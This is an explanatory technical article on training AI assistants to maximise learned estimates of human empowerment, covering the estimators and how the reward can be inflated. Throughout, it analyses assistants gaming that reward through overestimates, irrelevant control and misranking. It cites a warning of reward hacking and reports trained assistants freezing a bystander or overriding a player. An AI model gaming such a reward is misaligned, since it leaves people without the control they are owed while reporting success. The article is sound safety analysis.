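# Can an AI assistant inflate learned estimates of human empowerment?

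## What empowerment is and what it means to inflate an estimate of it

Empowerment measures, in units of information, how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed it as a common measure for the many particular things that living creatures seem to pursue. Sugar gives a bacterium more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. A creature with no pressing task might reasonably head for places where it has many options. In the early work, agents acted to increase their own empowerment. More recently, researchers have trained AI assistants to increase the empowerment of the person they help.

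But nobody can compute that person's empowerment exactly in environments much larger than toy ones, so the assistant's reward is an estimate, usually the output of a neural network. Training pushes the estimate up, but the person's control may not increase with it.

### Influence in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable X is before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes 2 bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once you learn something else. For an action A and a later state S,

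I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the state that remains for someone who knows the action.

Suppose a person is in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room, and a robot opens and shuts the doors. The person picks a door at random. If the robot has opened all four, the four rooms are equally likely, so an onlooker starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about where the person will end up and has none after learning which door the person chose. The mutual information between the person's choice and where they end up is therefore 2 bits. If the robot shuts every door, the person can still try any of the four but always ends up in the hall. The onlooker then has no uncertainty to begin with, so the mutual information is 0.

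Varied outcomes alone do not count as influence. Suppose a trick floor dropped the person into a random room no matter which door they tried. The onlooker would start with 2 bits of uncertainty and still have 2 bits after learning which door the person tried, so the mutual information would again be 0.

### Empowerment and effective empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues treated the environment as a communication channel. The agent's sequence of actions is the message that goes in, and what its sensors register some steps later is the message that comes out. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce:

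Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Because empowerment is a maximum over distributions of actions, it measures the agent's potential. The survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) stresses that the distribution that achieves the maximum is used to score a situation, and the agent need never behave that way. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. With four open doors, the agent has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If all four are shut, it can reach only one state, so it has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

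Oddly, locking one of the four doors leaves empowerment at 2 bits if staying in the hall was not already an option. The person can still bring about four different results, because they can enter one of three rooms or try the locked door and stay in the hall. Being stuck in the hall counts as one state, just as being in a bedroom does.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) drops the maximum. It defines effective empowerment as the mutual information between the person's current action and a future state while the person and the assistant follow their actual policies (rules for choosing actions). The paper draws the future state from a random time ahead, with nearer times more likely, and sums the mutual information over time with a discount, so that an assistant gets credit for leading the person toward influence they will have later.

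The reason for the change is that effective empowerment can be estimated using only logs of what people did and what happened afterwards. Finding the maximum requires knowing what would follow from actions the person never takes, under policies more capable than any on record.

The drawback is that effective empowerment measures habits as well as opportunities. Someone who always goes to the kitchen has an effective empowerment of zero in a house with four open doors, although the channel capacity is 2 bits. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) explains effective empowerment with two agents locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key, and credits the key-holder with more of it even if that agent chooses not to leave. This is true of channel capacity, but the formula the paper then uses takes the mutual information under the agents' current policies,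 so a key that is never used adds nothing.

Effective empowerment can rise because the world has become more responsive or because the person has become less predictable. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that people who know what they want tend to act on it in a fixed way, and that fixed behaviour in pursuit of one known goal generates no mutual information. They also prove that the information a person's actual behaviour generates can never exceed the capacity, because the capacity is a maximum over possible behaviours, including the actual one.

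### The case for empowering people without guessing their goals

The standard way to build a helpful machine is to have it infer what the person wants and act on that. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, point out that this fails when people do not behave as the machine's model of them predicts, or when their real goal is missing from the list of candidates. In one of their tests, a simulated person started in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side, and an assistant could move the blocks. With a short list of candidates that left out the true goal, the goal-guessing assistant succeeded in 55 percent of trials. When it failed, it had pushed a block onto the real goal, and the person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new evidence to correct its guess. An assistant that raised the person's empowerment succeeded every time, but took 4.8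 steps on average, against 2.57 for goal-guessing with a short list that included the true goal.

Du and colleagues also had autonomy in mind, writing that an empowerment objective "preserves the person's autonomy and ability to achieve any eventual state". If a robot can either clear a blocked corridor or carry the person down it, the objective favours clearing the corridor, because the person's own actions then determine where they end up. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to a coding assistant, training it to fill in predictable code and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78 percent of the time.

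There is a formal argument too. Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × (average reward the person obtains)

where β describes how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a certain level of reward. The proof needs every state to be reachable, and it needs the rewards people might hold to be spread uniformly over all the states. The uniformity assumption carries a great deal. If every state is as likely as any other to be what someone wants, then control over any of them is worth something, and the possibility of worthless control has gone before the proof begins. The guarantee also concerns true effective empowerment. It says nothing about an estimate.

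Several researchers who work on empowerment have doubts about it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, which they consider central to power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues deny that maximizing empowerment generally preserves people's ability to reach their goals, and give a counterexample, described below. Myers and colleagues raise the case of a family who decide to have a child and so have fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that maximized the family's options might get in their way. Empowering one person may also disempower another. Yang and colleagues trained assistants to empower one user of a shared gridworld and found that a bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the layouts they generated, depending on the conditions.

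### Why exact values stop at small worlds

When outcomes are partly random, counting reachable states no longer gives the capacity, and the standard method for finding it is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. The algorithm starts with equal weight on every action. It scores each action by how far its distribution of outcomes differs from the average distribution under the current weights. It then multiplies each weight by the exponential of the action's score, rescales the weights to sum to one, and repeats the scoring and reweighting until the capacity estimate stops changing.

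If two of the four doors open into the same room, equal weights make that room come up half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, so the mutual information is 1.5 bits. (Du and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot gains nothing by opening a door that leads where another one already does.) The doors to the unshared rooms score 2 bits each, and the two doors to the shared room score 1 bit each. After reweighting, the first two doors have a weight of one third each and the other two have one sixth each. All three rooms are now equally likely, and the mutual information is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which is the capacity. One round of reweighting is enough here, but noisy cases take many.

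The algorithm needs a table giving the probability of every outcome for every sequence of actions, and this table quickly becomes too large. In the maze that Salge and colleagues use as an illustration, the agent has five actions per step, so there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, add that the transition probabilities must be known, which they aren't in most environments, and that enumeration is infeasible when states are camera images. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, note that when states are described in text, a counting method treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states, although both describe the same position.

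Effective empowerment removes the search for the best action weights, but the mutual information still has to be calculated. In large worlds, an estimator, now usually a trained neural network, approximates it from samples. The estimator's output, called the reading, can be wrong, and for some widely used estimators it also cannot exceed a limit that depends on how many samples the network compares at once.

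### Three ways for the reading to go up while the person gains nothing

An assistant inflates an estimate of empowerment when it raises the estimate without giving the person more control over anything they might want. It can do this in three ways.

An *overestimate* is an estimate above the true mutual information. For example, if the robot has shut all four doors, the true value is 0, but the estimator might return 0.7 bits. An overestimate can be harmless. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator may be off by an additive constant, which doesn't change which policy scores best. An error that varies with what the robot does is dangerous, because training will then move the robot toward the situations where the error is largest.

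*Irrelevant control* is real influence over recorded states that does not help the person reach anything they might want. Suppose the robot locks all four doors, so the person cannot leave the hall, and wires each handle to a different lamp in a cellar nobody visits. The house's log records the lamps, and the person's choice of handle determines which one lights up. The true value and the reading are both 2 bits, the same as with four open doors.

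Klyubin and colleagues anticipated something similar. They noted that, under an empowerment objective, a creature that could produce and see a flash in the dark would keep both its eyes and its flash, whether or not the flash was useful. But their definition counted only effects the creature could perceive. Assistants trained on the full state of an environment do not have this restriction.

The counterexample from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues has exact empowerment values. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. Under one robot policy, every goal is attainable and the person can produce 13 distinguishable histories, which gives 3.70 bits of empowerment. Under the other, the robot blocks all four goals and gives the person a board of seven switches. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, so there are eight options per step and three steps give 9 bits. A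 robot that maximized the person's empowerment would choose the board, and adding switches or steps would increase the margin without limit.

*Misranking* happens when an estimator scores a less empowering situation as high as, or higher than, a more empowering one. With all four doors open, the true value is 2 bits and the estimator returns 0.9. With two doors open, there are three possible results (two rooms and the hall), so the true value is 1.58 bits, and the estimator returns 1.1. Both readings are underestimates, but the robot will shut two doors to get the higher one. A tie can be nearly as bad. An estimator that could never return more than 1 bit might score the two arrangements the same, and the robot would have no reason to open the other two doors.

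An uneven overestimate will often cause a misranking as well, but the failures require different evidence. Detecting an overestimate requires a setting where the true value is known, and the remedy is a better estimator or one that can only err on the low side. Neither such a test nor such an estimator helps with irrelevant control, because the estimate may already be exact. The evidence must instead show what the person can attain, and the remedy is to change which outcomes count or to replace the measure. Heitzig and Potham replace it with one based on the probability that a person would reach each of many possible goals.

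Measuring misranking requires pairs of situations whose true order is known, especially pairs near the top of the scale, because training moves the assistant toward those situations. Good average agreement between two measures is only weak evidence that they agree near the top. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared two exactly computed quantities, capacity and the information that a person's behaviour reveals about their goal, across 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.75, but the two quantities picked the same best state only 57.8 percent of the time.

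## How assistants turn estimated empowerment into a reward

To train an assistant by reinforcement learning, researchers let it act, score each step with a number called the reward, and adjust its policy so that it collects a higher total. For an empowering assistant, the reward is a reading of the person's empowerment, sometimes mixed with rewards for other things. There are three main ways to get the reading. One can simulate what the person might do and see how widely the results scatter, train a network to work out what the person did from what happened, or train a network to match situations with the futures that followed them. (For text, Ellis and colleagues instead compute an approximate upper bound from how predictable a language model finds a passage.)

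### Simulating what the person might do

Du and colleagues add the reading to an ordinary reward:

reward = R_original + c_emp × (estimated empowerment of the person)

In the assistant's reward, R_original covers whatever the assistant should do regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c_emp sets the weight on empowerment. In a gridworld with heavy blocks, empowerment was estimated by simulating 1,000 trajectories from the current position and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. In a world without chance, this is close to the definition of empowerment.

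Counting distinct final positions doesn't work when positions are continuous, because no two runs end in exactly the same place. Du and colleagues had this problem in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing site. In their version, a copilot can change the player's commands. At every state, they simulated 10 runs of random actions and used the variance of the lander's final positions in place of empowerment. They tried values of the weight c_emp from 0.00001 to 10 and found that 0.001 worked best. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover.

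The variance stands in for the total uncertainty about the outcome, but the method never subtracts the part that remains once you know the action, as mutual information does. Suppose a person's choices and the wind both push a craft around, each with a bell-shaped spread. The mutual information is then

½ log₂(total variance / wind variance)

In calm air the choices contribute a variance of 3 and the wind 1, which gives 1 bit. In a gusty spot the choices contribute 1 and the wind 7, which gives about 0.1 bits. But the total variance is 4 in the calm air and 8 in the gusts, so a copilot rewarded for variance would steer toward the gusts. Du and colleagues assume that the noise is the same everywhere and small compared with the effect of the actions, which rules this out. They also list noise that varies between states as a weakness of their method.

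The player and the copilot control the same craft, and the simulation doesn't specify which of them issues the random commands. Two copilots that bring the lander to the same state earn the same bonus there, even if one follows the player's commands and the other ignores them.

Yang and colleagues also run simulations, but they estimate mutual information instead of scatter. For each action the user could take, their program takes that action, has everyone move at random for the other two steps of a three-step horizon, and tallies where the user ends up. It then measures how much each tally differs from the average of all the tallies, as the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm does in its first round. With enough runs, scatter unrelated to the user's action cancels out, but with few runs the tallies differ by chance, and the formula counts those differences as influence.

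Yang and colleagues define effective empowerment under the policies that everyone actually follows, but in the rollouts used to estimate it, the user, the bystander and the assistant all move at random after the first step. During training, the simulated user instead plans a path to a goal, so the estimate doesn't quite measure what the paper sets out to measure.

That assumption may change what the assistant learns. When Yang and colleagues gave the assistant the power to freeze the bystander, assistants trained to guess the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96 percent of layouts, compared with 27 percent for assistants trained on the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant has less to gain by freezing the bystander because the rollouts already treat the bystander as a random mover.

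### Working out the action from the outcome

Mutual information is symmetric, so it can also start from the action:

I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S)

Here H(A | S) is how unsure an onlooker remains about the action after seeing the outcome. Computing it requires the true probability of each action given each outcome, which nobody has in a large world. In 2003 Barber and Agakov put a learned guess, q, in its place:

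I(A; S) ≥ H(A) + average of log q(A | S)

The network that supplies q is called the decoder. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) expresses the shortfall as the average divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's. This divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is a variational lower bound, which is exact when the decoder's probabilities match the true ones.

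In the hall with four open doors, a person picks one at random, so H(A) is 2 bits. A decoder that has learned which room lies behind which door gives the right door a probability of 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the reading is 2 bits, the true value. If the decoder gives the right door a probability of only 0.9, the reading is 1.85 bits. If an untrained decoder gives each door a probability of 0.25, the reading is 0.

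When all the doors are shut, the best decoder assigns a probability of a quarter to each door, which gives the true value of 0 bits. A decoder that wrongly assigns 0.7 to one door and 0.1 to each of the others gives −0.62 bits. A bad decoder can only lower the estimate, as long as the average is taken over fresh samples from the real environment and H(A) is correct.

The entropy H(A) is a particular problem for assistants. Poole and colleagues point out that this entropy is often unknown, and that the bound generally can't be evaluated without it. An agent that measures its own empowerment avoids the problem because its designers choose the distribution of actions. But an assistant measures a person's empowerment, and that person determines the distribution.

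Mohamed and Rezende used the bound to estimate an agent's own empowerment, which required finding the best action distribution as well as a decoder. Their algorithm alternates between training the decoder on stored experience to predict which sequence of actions led from a starting state to a final one, and shifting the action distribution toward sequences that the decoder recovers easily. It doesn't need the environment's transition probabilities, because it can estimate the average in the bound from samples. It also trains another network to predict the resulting empowerment value from the starting state alone, so it can then estimate empowerment with a single pass through that network.

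Two of these steps weaken the guarantee. In some models, the search for the best action distribution makes the spread of actions grow without limit, so Mohamed and Rezende constrain the entropy, which in practice puts an adjustable weight on H(A). The formula is Barber and Agakov's bound when the weight is 1, but a weight of 2 would give 2 bits for the hall with every door shut. The network that predicts the final value can also predict too high or too low, because its training penalizes both errors equally. The agent then pursues an approximation to a lower bound, and that approximation may be higher than the true value.

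In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020) applied the method to other people's empowerment. They trained a robot to cross a space shared with five simulated pedestrians. A learned estimate of the pedestrians' empowerment made up three quarters of the weight in the robot's reward, and the rest was for reaching its destination without collisions or uncomfortably close passes. The estimate used one network to model how a person might move, another as the decoder, and a third to predict the person's surroundings a moment later. They trained all three alongside the robot's own network.

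The simulated pedestrians, however, followed a fixed collision-avoidance rule. The paper describes the network for how a person might move as a "hypothetical human policy". The lower bound applies to the outcomes that the third network predicts. If that network wrongly predicts that people can step around the robot, the empowerment estimate can exceed the influence they really have.

A decoder will also learn any consistent arrangement, whether or not it makes sense to people. Suppose the robot rearranges the hall so that no door leads to the room named on its sign. The reading falls at first, but returns to 2 bits once the decoder has seen enough examples, even though a person who follows the signs now always ends up in the wrong room. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for the information that events reveal about a person's goal. In an example with two goals, the information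 is 0.9 bits when people attain their goal 90 percent of the time, and still 0.9 bits after a swap that prevents them from ever attaining it. This is a limitation of mutual information itself, so a better decoder would not help.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the most recent work on agents' own empowerment, keeps the decoder but has it recover skills instead of action sequences. Skills are whole policies, so they can react to events. A classifier identifies the skill from where the agent started and where it ended up. A state is empowering if many skills lead from it to recognizably different places. In theory the score is a lower bound on empowerment, but Ji and colleagues describe their version as approximate.

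They report that in continuous environments the classifier "aggressively overfit" to the state where the skill began, so they trained it on later states instead. In some experiments, they also restricted which variables counted, because an agent could otherwise score well by disturbing things that are controllable but meaningless. In Crafter, a survival game, they counted only what the agent was carrying.

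### Matching actions with futures

Ji and colleagues train their classifier with InfoNCE, and so does the best-known contrastive method for assistance. InfoNCE starts with K pairs of things that really occurred together, such as an action x and the state y that followed it. A critic f gives a score to any combination of an x and a y. The estimate is

InfoNCE = average over i of log [ exp f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ exp f(xᵢ, yⱼ) ) ]

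The numerator is the score of the true pair, and the denominator is the average score over all K candidates, including the true one. If the critic scores every combination the same, the ratio is 1 and the estimate is 0. If the true candidate always scores far above the rest, the ratio approaches K, so the estimate cannot exceed log K. Poole and colleagues first proved that the estimate's expected value is a lower bound on the mutual information.

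A critic's raw score is harder to interpret than the InfoNCE value. Poole and colleagues note that adding any function of one of the two variables to an optimal critic leaves it optimal. So a high score might only mean that the critic gives high scores to everything involving a certain state.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* builds its reward from raw scores, and so has to deal with this. Its method is called Empowerment via Successor Representations, or ESR. For each moment in the log, ESR picks a later state g at a random distance ahead. It then trains three encoders, networks that turn their input into a list of numbers:

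- φ(s, r, h) encodes the current state s, the assistant's action r and the human's action h.
- φ′(s, r) encodes the state and the assistant's action but leaves out the human's.
- ψ(g) encodes the later state.

A score is the inner product of two encodings: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. For N encodings x and their true partners y, training maximizes a symmetrized form of InfoNCE:

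Σᵢ [ log ( exp(xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ) ) + log ( exp(xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ·yᵢ) ) ]

One term picks out the right future for a given situation, and the other picks out the right situation for a given future. ESR applies this objective to φ paired with ψ and to φ′ paired with ψ. Requiring both kinds of match removes the freedom to add a function of one variable, and leaves only a constant. With ideal training, the scores are

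φ(s, r, h)·ψ(g) = log [ P(g | s, r, h) / (C₁ P(g)) ]

φ′(s, r)·ψ(g) = log [ P(g | s, r) / (C₂ P(g)) ]

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The reward subtracts one score from the other:

reward = (φ − φ′)·ψ = log [ P(g | s, r, h) / P(g | s, r) ] + constant

The general frequency of the later state, P(g), has dropped out. The remainder measures how much more likely that state is once you know what the person did. Its average over many steps is the mutual information plus the constant.

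Suppose a person in the hall chooses the door to the library, all doors are open, and the library makes up one in sixteen of the later states in the log. Given that choice, the person is certain to reach the library, so the φ score (leaving out the constants) is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. If the choice is unknown, the probability of reaching the library is one quarter, so the φ′ score is 2 bits, and the reward is the difference, also 2 bits. If every door is shut, the person stays in the hall whatever they choose, so the two scores are equal and the reward is 0.

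Because of this subtraction, ESR's reward is not guaranteed to be a lower bound, so errors in the scores can push it above the true value. If the φ score for the library is 0.5 bits too high and the φ′ score is 0.3 bits too low, the reward is 2.8 bits, although a choice among four equally likely doors can carry only 2 bits. The log K limit doesn't directly cap the reward either, because it applies to the InfoNCE value and ESR's reward is a difference of scores.

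The code also differs slightly from the definition. Myers and colleagues define effective empowerment without reference to the assistant's current action, but both φ and φ′ receive that action as input. They found that leaving the action out made learning worse, especially with more blocks in the grid, and they think including it reduces noise.

The two quantities can differ, though. Suppose a person and an assistant each set a switch at the same moment, and a lamp lights if exactly one switch is up. If the assistant sets its switch by tossing a coin, the person has no control over the lamp, and the mutual information between the person's choice and the lamp is 0. But anyone who knows the position of the assistant's switch can tell the person's choice from the lamp, so if the person picks at random, ESR's formula gives 1 bit. It also gives 1 bit if the assistant holds its switch still and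 the person does control the lamp, so it wrongly ranks the two cases as equal.

Myers and colleagues derive a variant that avoids sampling a later state by assuming that the values of ψ follow a bell-shaped distribution. Its reward contains a factor that grows exponentially with the squared length of φ, so a modest error in that length could cause a large error in the reward. They found this variant less effective in practice.

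### The loop between critic and policy

ESR trains the encoders and the assistant together, in a loop:

1. The person and the assistant act in the environment, and the program stores what happened in a replay buffer.
2. The program draws examples from the buffer and updates the three encoders with the contrastive objective.
3. It updates the assistant's policy to earn more of the reward computed from those encoders.
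4. The new policy goes back into the environment, and the loop repeats until training settles.

Step 2 trains the encoders only to match situations with futures, not to increase the reward. The incentive to raise the empowerment estimate comes from step 3. But the policy also affects what the encoders learn, because it determines which states enter the buffer that supplies their training data.

If the critic's scores are too high in a part of the environment that the assistant has rarely visited, step 3 will make the assistant go there more often. This might correct the error, because the buffer fills with examples from that part and the encoders train on them. The error might persist, though, if the policy reaches new errors faster than the encoders correct old ones, or if the encoders are too simple to represent what happens there. The algorithm alone doesn't determine which outcome occurs.

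The buffer makes the empowerment estimate lag, because some of the stored episodes come from earlier versions of the assistant. Effective empowerment depends on how the assistant behaves now, but an encoder trained on old and new episodes will blend the person's past influence with their current influence. The robot of van der Heiden and colleagues has a similar loop and also uses stored experience.

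Rollout methods have only half of this loop. They use a fixed formula, the variance of simulated end states, so their errors don't grow as the policy improves. More data doesn't shrink those errors either, so the reward gives a copilot that has found the gusty spot no incentive to leave.

Myers and colleagues' formulation assumes that the person and the assistant share the same state space. They warn that if the assistant can restrict the information in its own observations, this "could lead to reward hacking", in which the assistant earns a high reward without producing the result its designers wanted.

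### What the ESR theorem covers

The case for ESR rests partly on Myers and colleagues' theorem that the square root of effective empowerment is at most β/e times the person's average reward. The theorem assumes that every state is reachable and that the person is noisily rational, meaning that they choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the reward they can expect after it). At β = 0 the person acts at random, and at β = 2 they are about seven times as likely to choose an action worth 1 as an action worth nothing. The theorem also assumes that goals are spread uniformly, so that every way of dividing a fixed amount of value among the states is equally likely. Finally, the horizon must be long enough, though the theorem doesn't specify how long.

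The proof assumes a horizon so long that the person's present action no longer directly affects where they end up. The action and the distant future are related only because the person's goal shapes both, so the action cannot carry more information about the future than it carries about the goal. Reward enters the argument because a noisily rational person's actions reveal their goal only when some actions serve it better than others. In this limit, effective empowerment therefore reflects how much people's actions reveal about what they want more than how much any one action changes the future.

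The proof of the link to reward has a gap. Its lemma limits the information by the difference in value between the best and worst actions, but the proof then replaces that difference with the person's average reward, which can be smaller. The resulting limit fails, for example, when there are two equally likely goals and two actions, the right action is worth 0.1, the wrong one is worth nothing, and β is 1. The person's choice then carries about 0.0012 nats of information about the goal, but the limit in the proof is about 0.0004. The theorem may still be true, but this step needs a different argument.

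The assumption about goals matters more for a deployed assistant. Myers and colleagues say that other distributions of goals would require a correction term to favour the states people are more likely to want, and ESR's reward has no such term. The theorem doesn't cover the switchboard of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, because the person there has four goals and none of them concerns the switches.

Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't protect against errors in the encoders. If the true value is 0 but the encoders return 0.3, the theorem gives only the trivial guarantee that the person's average reward will be at least 0.

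| Method | What the reading estimates | Is it a bound? | What it assumes about the person | What the assistant's policy can influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of rollouts (Du and colleagues) | Scatter of simulated end states | No | Acts at random | Which states the simulations start from, including how noisy they are |
| Tallies of rollouts (Yang and colleagues) | Information between one action and the person's position three steps later | No; too few runs tend to raise it | Acts at random | Which states the simulations start from |
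| Variational, for the agent itself (Mohamed and Rezende) | The agent's own empowerment | A lower bound in theory; the entropy weight and the final network can break it | Nothing; there is no person | The states it visits and the decoder's training data |
| Variational, for other people (van der Heiden and colleagues) | Pedestrians' empowerment over the next moment | A lower bound only if the predicted outcomes are right | Moves according to a learned, hypothetical policy | The states it visits and the training data of all three networks |
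| Contrastive, ESR (Myers and colleagues) | Effective empowerment, given the assistant's current action | No; it is a difference of two scores | The assistant can observe the person's actions; the theorem also needs noisy rationality and uniform goals | The states it visits, the encoders' training data, its own action as an input to both scores, and how the person responds |

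## Theorems on how much information an estimator can report

Better training removes some of the error in a critic's estimates, but some would remain even with a perfect critic. InfoNCE estimates cannot exceed a fixed ceiling. Estimators without a ceiling can be so noisy that a single estimate is of little use, and a more general theorem limits how much information any procedure can report if it is guaranteed never to overestimate. How much these problems matter for an assistant depends on how much information there is to measure.

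### The ceiling on InfoNCE

Each term in the InfoNCE average is the logarithm of the ratio of exp f for the true pair to the mean of exp f over all K candidates. The true pair is one of the candidates and exp f is always positive, so the mean is at least 1/K of the true pair's value. The ratio is therefore at most K, and each term is at most log K. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the estimate is also at most log K. This holds for any critic, any environment and any total amount of data. With K = 64 the limit is 6 bits, and each further bit requires doubling the batch size.

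To see what happens near the ceiling, suppose a person picks at random among M action sequences, each with its own outcome. The true information is log₂ M bits. The ideal critic scores the matching outcome far above any other, so a term falls short of log K only when another record in the batch happens to have the same outcome. Each of the other K − 1 records does so with probability 1/M. The expected reading is then

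log K − average of log(1 + B)

where B, the number of duplicates, has a binomial distribution with K − 1 trials and success probability 1/M.

| Action sequences (M) | True information (bits) | InfoNCE reading with K = 64 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 3.82 |
| 32 | 5 | 4.60 |
| 64 | 6 | 5.18 |
| 128 | 7 | 5.55 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 5.94 |

The estimate starts to fall below the true value well before the true value reaches 6 bits. Increasing the number of outcomes from 128 to 1,024 raises the true value by 3 bits but the estimate by only about 0.4 bits.

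With K = 4,096, the estimates for the same two situations would be 6.98 and 9.81 bits, so a larger batch recovers most of the difference. However, Song and Ermon (2019) point out in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that a batch of n pairs needs n² evaluations of the critic. Poole and colleagues note that the ideal critic is the same for every batch size, so one can train it on small batches and use large ones only for the final measurement. That suits a researcher who measures something once, but training an assistant requires new estimates all the time.

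### What the ceiling does to training

Suppose an assistant's reward is the InfoNCE estimate minus a penalty for effort, and the penalty for taking the person from 128 possible outcomes to 1,024 is 0.5 bits. The assistant learns to stop at 128 because the estimate would rise by only 0.4 bits, even though the true gain of 3 bits easily justifies the effort.

When the true value is higher, noise is enough to hide an improvement. An increase in the true value from 10 bits to 20 would raise the reading by 0.06 bits. Even with the ideal critic, the reading at 10 bits varies by about 0.04 bits from batch to batch, because some batches contain more duplicates than others.

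These are misrankings. The ceiling can only lower an estimate, so it cannot cause an overestimate by itself. It also reduces the reward for some irrelevant control. In the switchboard example of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the switches gave the person 9 bits of empowerment and the useful arrangement gave 3.70. If the person chose evenly among the possible histories, the ideal critic with K = 64 would give estimates of 5.88 bits for the switches and 3.56 for the useful arrangement. The switchboard would still get the higher estimate, but adding more switches could raise it by at most 0.12 bits.

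The ceiling can also reverse the order of two situations, even if both true values are below it. This is because log K limits every term separately, so InfoNCE loses information that comes from a person's rarer choices. Compare these two people:

- One chooses evenly among 16 sequences, each with its own outcome. The true information is 4 bits and the reading is 3.82.
- The other stays put half the time, and otherwise picks at random among 256 sequences, each with its own outcome. The true information is 5 bits and the reading is 3.43.

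When the second person acts, the record should contribute 9 bits, but no term can exceed 6 bits. An assistant trained on these readings would prefer the first situation, although the second contains more information. People's habits are usually uneven, so this problem can occur even when the true value is below log K.

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* that such uneven cases are hard for most estimators. If a few records carry much more information than the rest, an average over a sample is unreliable even when the critic is accurate. They add that, in practice, estimators tend to miss the highly variable parts of the distribution and underestimate the mutual information.

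The critic also learns more slowly near the ceiling. *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2021) derives the gradient used to adjust the critic during training. For each true pair, it is the gradient of that pair's score minus a weighted average of the gradients for all the candidates, with the most weight on the highest scores. As the estimate approaches log K, almost all the weight falls on the true partner, so the two parts nearly cancel. Most training uses low-precision arithmetic, so rounding errors can then exceed what remains.

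Chen and colleagues' alternative, FlatNCE, leaves the true partner out of the weighted average, so the weight goes to the candidates that are easiest to confuse with it. FlatNCE's own value is always 1, so it can be used to train a critic but not to estimate the amount of information.

### When the ceiling matters

A person's choice among six actions carries at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. A batch of 128 pairs has a ceiling of 7 bits, well above that. If the person chooses evenly and each action has its own outcome, even a batch of K = 64 pairs gives an estimate of 2.53 bits, close to the true value of 2.58.

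As action sequences get longer, the information they can carry quickly reaches the most an estimator can report. With six actions to choose from at each step, three steps can carry up to 7.8 bits, and ten steps up to 25.8. The information also cannot exceed the entropy of the outcomes. If the log records only the person's position on a 10-by-10 grid, no sequence can carry more than 6.6 bits.

Information about the state can exceed the ceiling even when the person takes only one action. ESR, for example, compares encodings that include the person's action with encodings that leave it out. Suppose each of the 64 records in a batch comes from a different house, where the person chooses among four open doors. A critic can match each later state to its starting point from the house alone, so the InfoNCE value is 6 bits with or without the action. The difference is 0, as it would be if all the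 doors were shut, although the person's choice carries 2 bits.

ESR avoids this particular tie because its reward subtracts raw scores, which have no log K limit. With ideal encoders, the reward in the example averages 2 bits, which is the correct value.

But ESR still trains its encoders with a contrastive objective, so the fading gradient could affect it. Once the encoders can recognize the houses, a batch from 64 different houses provides almost no signal about what the person's choice adds. Batches that include several moments from the same house would restore some of that signal, because the encoders would have to tell apart outcomes that differ only in which door the person chose.

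### Estimators without a ceiling

Two other well-known estimators have no log K limit. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan introduced the one now called NWJ in 2010, and Belghazi and colleagues introduced MINE in 2018. Both compare the critic's scores for true pairs with its scores for shuffled pairs, in which the action and the outcome come from different records. If T is the critic's score, then

NWJ = average of T over true pairs − average of exp(T − 1) over shuffled pairs

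MINE = average of T over true pairs − log(average of exp(T) over shuffled pairs)

With the ideal critic and exact averages, both equal the true mutual information. The ideal critic depends on a ratio r, which is how much more likely a pair is in the true data than in the shuffled data. For MINE, the ideal T is log r, and for NWJ it is log r + 1. Both formulas then require the average of r over shuffled pairs, and this is where the noise comes from. Song and Ermon proved that with n shuffled pairs,

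variance of the average of r ≥ (e^I − 1) / n

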